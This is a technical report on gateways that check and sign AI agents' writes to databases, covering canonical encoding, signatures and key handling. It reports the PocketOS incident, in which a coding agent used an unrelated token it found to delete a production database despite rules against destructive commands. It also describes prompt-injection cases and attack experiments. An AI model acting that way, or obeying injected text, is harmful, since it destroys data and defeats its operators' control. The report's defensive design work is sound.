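# Signed and Semantically Checked Transactions for AI Agent Writes to Persistent Storage

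## What a signed and gated write is

A signed and gated write is a change to stored data that takes effect only after a separate program has examined the request and signed an approval for it. Engineers have proposed this for AI agents, which are language models that work on a task by calling tools in a loop, for instance to read mail, query a database or edit a file. Many of those calls change persistent storage, meaning any database, file store or agent memory whose contents outlast the session. A wrong row in a payments table can be enough to move money, unlike a mistake in a chat reply, which does little until somebody acts on it.

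A gateway, a trusted program between the agent and the store, receives each write request (the change the agent asks for, before any check) and allows or refuses it. The gateway puts the request in a fixed form, works out what the write would do, and signs an approval if the rules permit it. Another component, which holds the database credentials, verifies the approval before it writes anything. Most designs that follow this outline are research prototypes from 2026. No standard defines the arrangement, and the designs differ in many other ways, including the names of the parts.

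### Why a database accepts a mistaken write

Databases already have two defences, access control and transactions. Access control checks the caller's account against a list of what that account may do. Transactions group changes so that they take effect together or not at all. The database can discard the changes until the commit, when they become durable and visible to others. Transactions usually come with four guarantees, known as ACID: atomicity (all or nothing), consistency (the result obeys the database's declared constraints), isolation (concurrent transactions do not disturb each other) and durability (committed data survives a crash).

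None of the four addresses whether anyone should have made the change. flashdba's *Transactions Assume Intent. Agents Don’t Guarantee It*, a post on a database blog, describes a supplier-payments agent that classified an invoice as a duplicate and suppressed the payment. The invoice was a resubmission for a partly fulfilled order, but the agent's context did not show this. The agent had proper credentials, policy permitted the amount, no constraint failed, and the log shows an ordinary transaction.

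Nightly batch jobs have long written to databases with nobody watching, so the post's claim that a human stood behind every commit for fifty years goes too far. But a programmer wrote each of those jobs for a known purpose, and it does much the same thing every night. An agent composes its writes as it runs, from whatever text it has read. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) lists what can go wrong even when a plan executes cleanly: the wrong tool, unsupported claims, stale observations, or a result that departs from what the user wanted.

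Suppose a user asks for a refund on order 7319 and the agent writes one for order 7391. If both orders exist, either refund would satisfy every constraint and arrive from the same account. The database can't detect the error because it never receives the user's request.

### A refund, from request to commit

An employee of an online shop asks an agent to record a refund of 42.00 euros on order 7319. The shop has a policy, a set of written rules for which writes it allows, for whom and under what conditions. This policy allows refunds of up to 100 euros per customer per day. The write goes through six steps.

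1. The agent calls the refund tool with the order number, the amount and the currency. A request signature may come with the call, made with a key that belongs to the agent or to the employee, to show which key asked for the write.
2. The gateway adds facts that the agent must not choose for itself, such as the authenticated user and the session. It writes the whole request in canonical form, the single fixed byte sequence for that request, and computes a digest, a short hash that changes if any byte changes.
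3. The gateway runs its semantic checks, which concern what the write would do or whether it fits the task, as opposed to who sent it or how the sender formatted it. It looks up the customer behind order 7319 and adds up the day's refunds. If that customer has already had 30.00 euros, the new total is 72.00 and the request passes. If the customer has had 60.00, the total would reach 102.00 and the gateway refuses. It may also compare the order and the amount with the employee's instruction.
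4. The gateway issues a signed approval: a statement that this exact request may go ahead, with the digest, a time limit and a nonce (a value that works only once, so that nobody can use an old approval again).
5. The executor, the component that holds the storage credentials, recomputes the digest from the request it is about to carry out. It checks that digest against the approval, then the signature, the time limit and the nonce, and it stops if any of them fails.
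6. The executor inserts the refund and commits.

The refunds table has a trigger, a procedure that the database runs automatically whenever a row is inserted. This trigger adds the refund amount to the customer's balance, so the commit changes two tables, although only one of them appears in the request.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) calls the two halves of such a procedure PREVIEW and COMMIT. In its example, an agent tries to send an invoice to an approver. The gateway's fixed form covers the recipient, the channel, the caller, the session and the version of the invoice, so if the agent's program changes the recipient after approval, the executor computes a different digest and refuses.

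*ZeroGate* (2026) follows one real 128-byte test write to cloud storage. A review service checks the policy and signs a pass, a gate verifies the pass and marks it as used in a local database, and an effect service writes the object under its own cloud identity. The paper cautions that these are logical responsibilities, not independently secured services. The same caution applies to any diagram of this kind, because components drawn as separate boxes fail together if they run in one process under one account.

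Other systems divide the work differently. In *MutMem* (2026), the database itself verifies the signature on each change to an agent's memory. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) turns most authorized writes into drafts for a person to review, unless an operator has switched on automatic execution for a limited time. *Cordon* (2026) holds actions that affect the outside world in an outbox until validation succeeds. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) returns only a verdict by default and leaves execution to the agent's own software. This is weaker than using a separate executor if the software can ignore the verdict.

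### Digests, shared keys and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, calls this value a message digest. Changing 42.00 to 42.01 in a request changes its digest, and finding a second request with the same digest is infeasible in practice. But computing a digest takes no secret, so anyone who alters the request can also compute a matching digest. The digest therefore protects the request only if something else stops them from replacing the digest too.

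A message authentication code adds a secret key that the sender and receiver agree on beforehand. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares the tags. According to NIST's *Message Authentication Codes MAC*, this method assures the integrity of the message and the authenticity of its source. Kodathala's gateway uses HMAC, a common type built on a hash function. Each user has a key, and the tag covers the user's identifier, the session, a hash of the message, a nonce and a timestamp. By default, the timestamp must fall within a 300-second window.

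The drawback is that both ends hold the same key, so either can make a valid tag. According to a Rutgers University text on message integrity, the recipient can check a tag but cannot use it to convince a third party that the other key holder sent the message. If the shop's gateway and executor share a key, the executor can forge approvals, and an auditor investigating a disputed refund cannot tell from the tag which of the two made it.

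In a public-key signature scheme, a private key makes signatures and a public key can only verify them. If the gateway holds the private key and the executor has only the public key, the executor can check approvals but cannot create them. *MutMem* uses public-key signatures. Ma and Schmid use HMAC, with a key that only the trusted components hold, which seems reasonable where one organisation runs everything and doesn't need to prove approvals to outsiders.

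NIST warns that security under its standard depends on keeping the private key secret, and that conformance does not make a particular implementation secure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a signature on a record of an action shows that the signer committed to the record's accuracy, but does not prove that the action happened.

### Five questions a check may answer

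Calling a write "verified" is ambiguous because the word can refer to at least five different checks, and a request can pass one and fail another.

| Question | In the refund example | What addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Does the request come from the employee's session? | The request signature, or a login that the gateway has authenticated |
| Has anyone altered the request? | Is it still 42.00 euros on order 7319? | The digest and the signed approval, which the executor verifies |
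| Does policy permit it? | Does the day's total stay within 100 euros? | Rules in the gateway |
| Does it match the task? | Did the employee ask for this order and this amount? | A semantic check against the recorded task, or a person's confirmation |
| Is its content true? | Is the customer really owed the money? | No part of the design |

Much of the literature starts from the gap between the first and third questions. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, observes that ordinary identity and access management governs who may act but not whether a specific action should run. Kodathala likewise separates "who is asking" from whether that caller may take a particular action. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, pair integrity (the operation is authentic and unmodified) with intent, and argue that neither suffices alone. They define intent as compliance with the organisation's policies,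 so their guarantee covers the third question but not the fourth. Elsewhere, "intent" means what the user wanted, so a builder comparing systems should check which meaning applies.

Several designs do not determine whether a write matches the task. Fatmi excludes this check on purpose. He holds that the same action, under the same policy and state, should always get the same decision, and that interpreting intent would break that property. Ma and Schmid say that an action their policy allows may still be wrong for what the user intended.

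*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) does attempt it, for agents that ask a hardware device to sign documents. When the operator already has the exact document, a trusted program registers its digest before the agent starts, and any other document fails the comparison. When the agent has yet to write the document, there is nothing to compare with, so a second language model judges whether the request fits the instruction, and a person makes the final decision. The refund is one of the easier cases because the employee named an order and an amount. An instruction to "refund everyone affected by last week's delay" would require the gateway to make a judgement.

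None of these checks can establish that a write is true. If a customer falsely reports that a parcel never arrived and the employee believes it, the refund still has a genuine requester, unaltered bytes and a permitted amount, and it matches the task. The gateway could consult the courier's delivery record, but the check would then depend on whether that record is right. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of business dealings between agents, concedes that an organisation in control of its own gateway can also sign false statements. The signatures in its design help to establish only who made a statement.

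### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads text in some content and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (December 2025), gives the example of a model that scores job applications, one of which includes a CV with a hidden instruction to approve the candidate.

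SQL injection, the older attack in David C's title, also disguises commands as data, but parameterised queries prevent it by sending commands and data to the database engine separately, so the engine can never execute the data. A language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this, and he advises builders to focus on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do.

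He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after a much older problem. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, at a company that sold computer time. The company's compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to state on whose authority it was opening each file.

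An executor with database credentials is in the compiler's position, and cryptography alone does not solve the problem. Sambrook and Sovio make this point about keys locked inside hardware. An attacker cannot steal such a key but can still get the agent to use it, because the device will sign any request that arrives through a valid session, including one that began as a sentence in an email.

### Three threats

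Even without an attack, an honest agent might swap two digits and request the refund on the wrong order, 7391. The signature would be valid, the bytes intact and the amount within the limit, so only a comparison with the task could catch the mistake. If the agent had written 420.00 euros, the policy rule would have stopped the write, and no comparison with the task would have been needed.

An agent steered by content it has read is harder to deal with. A customer's message might contain text that leads the agent to refund some other order, even though the agent's software is untouched and the employee is properly logged in. Kodathala argues that identity checks are enough when the injected text invokes somebody else's authority, because a claim in a message confers none. But he acknowledges that when the injected instruction runs under the logged-in user's own authority, only his design's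 rules on arguments and call rate still limit the agent.

In the worst case, the attacker controls the agent process and does not need to persuade a model. Ma and Schmid assume that such a process will invent requests, tamper with them after approval, replay old approvals and mix up sessions. The digest, the time limit and the nonce counter the tampering and the replay. The process can also use any key within its reach, so a request signature made with the agent's key shows only that the process made the request. A signature from the employee's own device would show more. If the gateway enforces only policy, the attacker can still make any write the policy permits. For example, a limit of 100 euros per customer per day does not stop the attacker from sending 100 euros to each of a thousand customers, unless another rule caps the total.

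### What has to be trusted

The trusted part consists of the gateway with its policy and signing key, the executor, and the store. The agent, its prompts and everything it reads are outside it. Ma and Schmid state that their guarantees do not hold if the gateway or the executor is compromised. They also require clocks that roughly agree, a record of used approvals that survives a crash, and complete mediation, which means that no write can reach the store without going through the check. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) also counts whoever supplies the facts behind a decision as trusted. For the refund, that includes the table from which the gateway adds up the day's refunds. An agent that could edit that table some other way could lower the total to fit another refund under the limit.

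Researchers disagree about where the checking code should run. Rajagopalan and Rao embed it in the software frameworks that agents run on, and assume that an attacker who controls the application cannot corrupt it there. If an attacker does corrupt it, they rely on the remote side to verify the call independently. Kodathala puts the gateway on a separate machine, arguing that a permission system inside a compromised process is itself compromised. His approach looks safer against the third threat because it does not depend on the integrity of the agent's host.

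The trigger also belongs to the trusted part, because anyone who can rewrite it can change what an approved refund does to the customer's balance. The request, digest and signature would all still verify.

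## Making the gateway the only way to write

If the shop's agent has its own database password, it can insert a refund without going through the gateway. The digest, the policy and the signed approval then protect nothing, because no component checks them. Saltzer and Schroeder named the missing requirement complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which means that the system must check that every access to every object is authorized.

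They meant this to hold during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, so restoring a backup counts as a write that needs a check. They also distrusted programs that reuse the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since then. For example, an executor that has cached a key as valid will keep accepting it after the owner revokes it.

### The PocketOS deletion

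PocketOS is a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses. It kept its database on Railway, a cloud hosting platform. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI agent deleted that database with a single call on 24 April 2026.

The founder, Crane, gave his account a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He writes that the agent was the code editor Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. While working in staging, a test copy of the system, it tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume, the disk that holds a database's files. It searched for an API token, a string that a program sends to show that it may use a service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent it to Railway with the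 command `volumeDelete`, and the production volume was gone nine seconds later.

Crane complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed and that this one had account scope, the broadest available, but he concedes that the token-creation page did not make the choice obvious. Both are partly right. According to Railway's *Public API*, an account token reaches everything the account holder can reach, a workspace token reaches one workspace, and a project token reaches one environment within a project. The documentation describes no way to limit any of the three to particular operations. A project token for staging would have stopped the deletion. But managing a live site's domains presumably takes a token for production, which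 might still have been able to delete the production volume.

The command was authenticated with a valid token, and Railway's API treated it as it would have treated a call from a deployment script, so a stronger login would have made no difference. A legal commentary on Mondaq is wrong to call the command unauthenticated.

Reports differ on what PocketOS got back. Crane wrote that Railway's backups had been lost with the volume and that his newest usable copy was three months old. He restored that copy and spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Techzine likewise reported that recent months of data could not be fully recovered. Both accounts match what was known about 30 hours after the deletion, when Crane published his post and Railway could not yet tell him whether recovery was possible. On 27 April he announced that Railway's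 chief executive had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of its data. The data therefore seems to have been missing for about three days, though the claim of a complete recovery comes mainly from Railway.

Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had cascaded to the backups, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard. He adds that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, but does not say which copy was used to restore the database.

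Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake, but only in its dashboard. Customers who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to undo it, while the API deleted volumes immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer lost a production volume the same way. In *Postgres volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reports calling `volumeDelete` on the wrong one of two volumes and doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replies that the API bypasses the dashboard's safeguard. After the PocketOS incident, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour window, according to its *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026), and it now delays deleting the backups too. But Railway's *Backups* still lists as a caveat that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so customers need a copy somewhere else.

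### Which controls would have helped

Written instructions did not stop the agent. Crane says Cursor's system prompt and his own project rules both covered destructive commands, and the agent quoted such a rule when he later asked it for an explanation.

Database permissions would not have stopped the deletion either, because the call removed the disk underneath the database, and the database never received a statement to reject. A gateway that signs approvals for refunds would not have helped, because the agent's call did not pass through a gateway. A signature check would have worked only if Railway's API had required a signed approval before deleting a volume.

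Several other controls would have worked. Railway could have refused the call if the token had covered only domain operations. The agent could not have made the call if it had lacked access to the token, or if its machine had been unable to contact Railway's API. Crane also asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests a typed volume name, a text message or an email. The typed name is the weakest of these because an agent can enter it. A text message would be much better if it went to a phone whose messages the agent can't read.

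The 48-hour delay lets people reverse a deletion if they notice it in time. People notice a missing database within minutes, but a wrong refund may go unseen until the end of the month.

### Listing every write path

The builder should start the inventory from the store, listing for each table, file or memory the accounts and programs that can change it or whatever it is stored on. Starting from the agent's list of tools would miss cases like PocketOS, where nobody had given the agent a tool for deleting volumes.

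- **Direct connections.** Any program with a database login can write, including a reporting tool or a shell on the agent's machine. Some logins cannot be narrowed. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, notes that a credential for the hosted database Prisma Postgres gives read and write access to the whole database, with no read-only option. An agent should never hold a credential like that.
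- **Admin tools.** These include database consoles, hosting dashboards and the APIs behind them. They can often delete the store itself, as well as the rows in it.
- **Migrations.** These scripts change the structure of a database, usually with high privileges. Prisma, which makes a migration tool as well as the hosted database, writes that the tool used to respond to a mismatch by offering to reset the database and erase all data. Version 6.5 dropped the offer, and version 6.15 refuses the most destructive commands from an agent until a human consents. That refusal depends on the tool recognising that its caller is an agent. It is safer to run migrations from a release process whose account the agent can't use.
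- **Batch imports.** A nightly job may load refunds from a file under its own account. If the agent can edit the file, it can write to the table without ever connecting to the database.
- **Restores.** Loading yesterday's backup removes today's refunds. If the executor keeps its list of used nonces in the same database, the restore also erases the record that today's approvals have been used, and any that have not yet expired will work a second time. That list needs a home that the restore does not touch.
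- **Tokens left in files.** Configuration files, command histories and environment variables often contain working credentials. Deleting the file is not enough, because a copy may survive elsewhere. The token has to be revoked at the service that issued it.

Restricting a person's access does not necessarily restrict the tokens they have created. Railway's access groups hide projects from some members, but Railway warns that using this feature does not change what workspace tokens can access.

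An inventory of write paths will probably miss some. One way to find them is to have the executor store the approval's identifier with every row it writes, and to search regularly for rows with no matching approval in the gateway's log. Such a row came from an unlisted path or from a fault in the executor.

### Leaving one writer

Once the paths are known, the builder takes write rights away from everything except one writer. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the main steps for the refund example might look like this:

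```sql
REVOKE ALL ON refunds, balances FROM agent_role, PUBLIC;
GRANT SELECT ON refunds TO agent_role;
REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION record_refund(text, text) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION record_refund(text, text) TO executor_role;
```

The agent can now read refunds but not write them. `PUBLIC` means every account, and the third line is needed because PostgreSQL lets every account run a new function by default. `record_refund` is a stored procedure, a small program kept inside the database. It takes the request and the signed approval, verifies the approval, and inserts the row with the rights of its owner, an account that nobody logs in with.

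These four lines can fail in a few ways. The agent's account inherits the rights of any group it belongs to, so the builder has to check its memberships too. A table's owner can always grant itself access again, so the agent's account must not own any of these tables. Tables created later will get whatever default rights the database applies at that time. The procedure also needs a fixed search path, the list of places where the database looks for a table by name. Otherwise a caller might get it to use a different table with the same name, making the procedure a confused deputy.

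The alternative is a separate executor that verifies the approval in its own code and then writes with an ordinary database login. This is easier to build, and it works with stores that cannot run procedures. But anyone who steals that login can write whatever the account permits, approved or not. When the check runs inside the database, a thief with the executor's login still needs a valid approval for each refund. The extra work of building the check into the database seems worth it for tables where a write moves money.

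Neither arrangement restricts a database superuser, because that account bypasses permission checks. A superuser can insert a refund directly, turn off the trigger that updates the balance, replace `record_refund` with a version that verifies nothing, and edit any log kept in the same database. Whoever administers the server or the hosting account has similar power, because they control the system the database runs on. So the agent, the gateway and the executor should never run as superuser, and people allowed superuser access should get it for one task at a time.

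A superuser still can't forge an approval if the gateway keeps its private key on another machine. If the superuser also can't reach the gateway's log, and someone outside the database team runs the search for unmatched rows, the search will expose a directly inserted refund.

### Where the signing key lives

What a signature proves depends on who can get the key to sign.

| Where the key is | What a valid signature shows | What can still go wrong |
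|---|---|---|
| In the agent process | This process, or someone who copied its key, made the request | A misled agent signs whatever it has been led to ask for |
| In the gateway | The gateway approved these exact bytes | The rules may be wrong, and whoever controls the gateway can approve anything |
| On the user's device | The device signed, and if it showed the request and waited, someone confirmed it | Software may sign without asking, or the person may confirm without reading |
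| In a hardware module | The module made the signature, and copying its key is very hard | The module signs for any caller with access to it |

A hardware module can store any of the other keys. It is most useful for the gateway's key, because that key can authorise every write in the system.

For the refund, the executor must verify the gateway's signature. A key on the employee's device adds evidence of who asked, provided the device displays the order number and the amount. If the device signs only a chat message, the agent still chooses what goes into the request. A key in the agent process adds little protection if the agent is misled, but it helps an investigator tell one agent's requests from another's.

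### Replacing and withdrawing keys

Rotating a key replaces it with a new one but does not necessarily revoke the old one, which means making it stop working. A builder who assumes that it does may leave a stolen key usable. Datta warns that creating a new connection string for Prisma Postgres does not disable the old one, and that the `connection rotate` command is not enough after a leak. On Railway, by contrast, withdrawing an application's access immediately invalidates every token it holds, according to *Authorized Apps*.

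Routine rotation of the gateway's key need not interrupt refunds. The operator creates a new key pair and gives the executor the new public key, while the executor still accepts the old one. The gateway then starts signing with the new private key. Once the last approval signed with the old key has expired, the operator removes the old public key from the executor. If approvals last five minutes, the overlap need only be slightly longer. A shared HMAC key takes more care because the new secret has to be sent to both the gateway and the executor.

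After a theft, the old and new keys should not overlap, so the operator removes the old key first and agents resubmit any waiting requests. Someone then has to compare every write since the earliest possible time of the theft with the gateway's log, because a forged approval will pass verification. Auditors need to keep the old public key to check older records, along with the date from which they should stop trusting it.

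A stolen credential can give an attacker access beyond its intended use, as happened in an attack on Railway itself in October 2026. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), an attacker partially escaped a customer build at 07:28 UTC on 20 October and took a credential from the build server. Railway intended the credential only for completing builds, but the internal system that scheduled builds treated anyone holding it as a trusted client. The attacker used that system to read the stored histories of other builds, including some customers' secrets.

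An alert reached an engineer at 13:58, and Railway revoked and replaced the credential at 17:28. By then the attacker had also copied Railway's source code, which helped them move through other systems. They eventually decrypted customer variables, the settings where customers keep passwords and keys, for at most 1.85 percent of workspaces, or about 100,000. The following evening Railway invalidated every user session and token on the platform.

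Railway intended to limit the credential, but the scheduling system did not enforce the limits. An executor should therefore have an explicit list of the keys it accepts and the kinds of write each may approve, so that a key for refunds cannot also approve a salary change. The ten hours between theft and revocation are also a reason to keep approvals and tokens short-lived, since many will then expire before anyone knows something is wrong.

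### aiAuthZ: a gateway on a separate host

Kodathala's aiAuthZ runs the gateway on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. An administrator first gives each user a secret key and one of four roles (owner, member, guest or system). The agent's software gets a service token of its own, which never stands for a user. If the shop adopted the system, a refund would go through these steps:

1. The employee's client signs the message asking for the refund and sends it to the gateway, which checks the timestamp, the HMAC tag and the nonce.
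2. The first verified message ties the session to that employee, and the gateway rejects messages in the session from anyone else. The latest verified message becomes the active one for a limited time.
3. The agent's software submits the tool call together with the identifier of the active message. Without a recent message from a verified user, the gateway refuses the call.
4. The gateway checks whether the employee's role may use the tool, then whether the arguments are acceptable, and then how often the tool has run. It refuses any tool that the policy does not list.
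5. The gateway adds the decision to a log in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain. It returns the verdict with a reason.
6. In an optional mode, the gateway also carries out the call. It holds the passwords and API keys, which the agent knows only by placeholder names, and inserts them after it has authorised the call.

The employee's tag covers the message, not the tool call. If the agent swaps two digits and asks for a refund on order 7391, the call still carries the same valid message identifier. The built-in argument rules cover file paths, web addresses, recipients and the size of a write. None adds up a customer's refunds for the day, so the shop would have to write its 100-euro rule itself.

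The gateway also has to be the agent's only way to write. Kodathala connected it to two agent programs and left their own shell, file and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools and never called the gateway. He offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest: a scanner that flags overlapping tools in the configuration, a network whose only exit is the gateway, and the credential store in step 6. The ranking assumes that the gateway holds every secret. In the PocketOS case, a forgotten token was on disk, so the closed network would have been more useful than the credential store.

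Kodathala's main experiment covers only calls that reach the gateway. He gave 15 language models eight attack scenarios, adapted from a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead live agents. Each model faced each scenario five times, and he counted the scenario as a failure if the model made the dangerous call even once. The models refused between 38 and 100 percent of the scenarios, excluding one model that completed only four. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call succeeded for any model. This was nearly certain in advance because the test caller was never an owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. Kodathala acknowledges this, but argues that the gateway is valuable because it gives the same outcome with any model. Evaluating the policy added at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, but a network trip to a separate machine takes longer.

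A second test from the same study gives better evidence of what the user's signature contributes. The full design blocked all nine cases. A version that had argument rules but did not check identity on each message blocked four, and one that relied on delegation tokens alone blocked none. In the five cases that only the full design blocked, the attacker posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner legitimately needs. Kodathala rebuilt the two weaker versions from the ideas behind competing systems, so the test compares components rather than the systems themselves.

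He also ran the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants prompt injections in an agent's work, with two models and 20 pairs of task and attack for each condition. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attacks that achieve their goal, was already zero without any defence, so the gateway could not lower it. The gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker, using a list of known payees. Identity checks did not help, because calls prompted by the injected text carried the user's own authority. The list also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100 to 80 percent.

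### AgenticOS: an agent with no credentials to find

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the restriction into the operating system. Ordinary systems give a program general abilities, such as opening a file or a network connection, and then check permissions. In the proposed architecture, the agent runs in a compartment without those abilities. Before it starts, it must submit a structured manifest declaring what it will read, where it will write, which network addresses it needs and which steps require a person's confirmation. The system then generates an interface with only the declared operations. If the manifest lists no network access, the compartment has no function for reaching the network.

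A layer called the Logic Shutter decides whether to authorise requests, as aiAuthZ's gateway does. It compares each request with the manifest and issues a capability token bound to that agent, manifest and chain of requests. The Semantic Boundary Gateway, despite its name, is closer to what this report calls an executor. It carries out operations that the Logic Shutter has authorised, without judging intent, and holds all private keys, access tokens, certificates and session cookies. The agent gets permission to perform a named operation, such as uploading a file, but never receives a credential that it could copy.

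In the PocketOS case, such an agent could not have opened the unrelated file unless its manifest listed it, and even with the token it could not have sent its own request to Railway. But this protection depends on the manifest. Zhao and colleagues assume that manifests and policies come from a trusted source, and a manifest or policy that permitted volume deletion for a staging task would allow the same mistake. They also list several existing technologies for building the compartment but leave the choice open. Most builders will find it more practical to combine a closed network with a gateway that holds the credentials, which gives much of the same protection on an ordinary operating system.

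## Putting the request in a fixed form and signing it

A signature protects only the bytes that were signed, so the executor can rely only on what those bytes contain. Before choosing an algorithm, the builder has to decide which facts to include and how to encode them, so that each request has exactly one encoding and no two requests share the same one. If the builder makes a mistake here, the approval still verifies, but it also fits a write that the gateway never examined.

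### The fields to sign

For the refund of 42.00 euros on order 7319, the signed data should include these fields. The values are made up.

| Field | In the refund | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | `refund-agent` | Another agent can use the approval |
| User | `employee-17` | An approval for one employee works for a colleague with fewer rights |
| Session | `s-5521` | A request from one conversation can take effect in another |
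| Operation | `refund.record` | The same order and amount could pass as a new charge |
| Target object | Order 7319 | The approval fits any order |
| Target version | Version 12 of the order | The refund goes through even if someone cancelled the order after the check |
| Arguments | 42.00, `EUR` | The amount or currency can change after approval |
| Policy version | `refunds-v8` | Nobody can tell which rules the gateway applied, and an approval under an old limit outlives a stricter one |
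| Nonce | A long random value | One approval can record the refund twice |
| Expiry | 10:05 UTC | Today's approval still works next month |
| Key identifier | `gateway-key-4` | The executor has to try every key it accepts |

The gateway takes the caller, user, session and policy version from its own records and reads the order's version from the database. The agent supplies only the operation, the order and the arguments. All of these go into the canonical form, while the nonce, expiry and key identifier go into the signed approval. If the design also has a request signature, that signature needs its own nonce and expiry. Otherwise someone could resubmit an old request and get a new approval.

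The gateway should also fill in any values the agent leaves out before computing the digest. For example, if the agent omits the currency and the refund tool defaults to euros, the gateway should write `EUR` into the request. Otherwise, a later change to the default could change what the approval means. The gateway should refuse a request with arguments it does not recognise, because it cannot check them and the refund tool might act on them.

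The key identifier matters least for security. If someone alters it, the executor picks the wrong key and verification fails. It is mainly useful for key rotation, but signing it adds only a few bytes.

### One encoding for each request

Agents usually send tool calls as JSON, a text format made of named fields. A program can write the same refund in many ways, such as by reordering the fields or adding spaces, and each version has a different digest. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020), also known as RFC 8785, defines a single form for JSON data so that hashing and signing give repeatable results. The scheme sorts the fields by name, writes text and numbers by the rules of ECMAScript (the standard behind JavaScript), and accepts only I-JSON, a restricted subset of JSON. RFC 8785 is informational and not an Internet standard, so two systems that exchange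 signed requests have to agree explicitly to use it.

In this form, the refund request is a single line with no spaces between its parts:

```json
{"amount":"42.00","caller":"refund-agent","currency":"EUR","operation":"refund.record","order":"7319","order_version":"12","policy":"refunds-v8","session":"s-5521","user":"employee-17"}
```

Programs can still exchange the original text, with each end computing the canonical form. This is convenient but risky if the text contains the same field twice, as in `{"order":"7319","order":"731"}`. Some JSON parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. Suppose the executor checks the digest with a parser that keeps the first, then passes the original text to a refund tool that keeps the last. The digest check passes for order 7319, but the tool refunds order 731. I-JSON forbids duplicate fields, but a canonicalisation library that receives data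 after parsing can't detect them. The gateway therefore needs a parser that rejects duplicates, and the executor should write from the fields it has verified, not from the original text.

Large numbers can also give two different requests the same canonical form. ECMAScript stores ordinary numbers in a 64-bit floating-point format, which represents every whole number exactly only up to 9,007,199,254,740,992. The next whole number, 9,007,199,254,740,993, is rounded down to that value. If a shop uses long, automatically generated order numbers, requests for two different orders could become identical. Writing order numbers as text avoids this.

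Amounts are safer as text too, or as a whole number of cents. As text, `42.0` and `42.00` are different values, so the gateway should require exactly two decimals. *Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026), a system that records an agent's steps for later verification and replay, is stricter. Its canonical form for identifying a step rejects floating-point values and raw bytes, because different platforms may encode them differently.

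Text normalisation is a subtler problem. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows the "é" in a customer's name to be either one character or a plain "e" followed by a combining accent. The two look the same on screen but have different bytes, and RFC 8785 does not convert one to the other. Usually the worst result is a needless refusal. The difference becomes dangerous when the gateway converts the name to a standard spelling for its policy check but signs the original, because the check and the write then use different strings. For example, if the database treats the two spellings as two customers, each might get its own daily limit.

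The gateway should normalise text once, on arrival, and then check, sign and pass on the normalised text. Normalisation does not merge lookalike letters from different alphabets, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". The simplest fix is to restrict order numbers, account names and other identifiers to unaccented Latin letters, digits and a few punctuation marks.

### Where one field ends and the next begins

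If a builder skips JSON and joins the order number directly to the amount before hashing, order 7319 for 42.00 euros and order 731 for 942.00 euros both become `731942.00` and have the same hash.

| Encoding | Order 7319, 42.00 euros | Order 731, 942.00 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Joined directly | `731942.00` | `731942.00` |
| With length prefixes | `4:73195:42.00` | `3:7316:942.00` |

The gateway would check the refund of 42.00 euros, find it within the limit of 100 euros, and sign the request. The signature would also verify for a refund of 942.00 euros on the other order, because both requests give the hash function the same input and even a sound hash function would return the same hash for both.

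A separator such as the `|` in `7319|42.00` works as long as no field can contain it. A free-text field, such as the reason for the refund, can contain almost anything, so the builder would need a reliable way to mark separators that belong to the text.

A length prefix avoids the problem. The program writes the length of each field, a colon and then the field. The reader gets the length from the digits before the colon, then reads exactly that many bytes, whatever they are. Both programs must count bytes, not characters, because "é" takes two or three bytes in UTF-8. RFC 8785 already marks the boundaries inside a JSON object with quotation marks and field names, but length prefixes are still useful for joining that object to other data.

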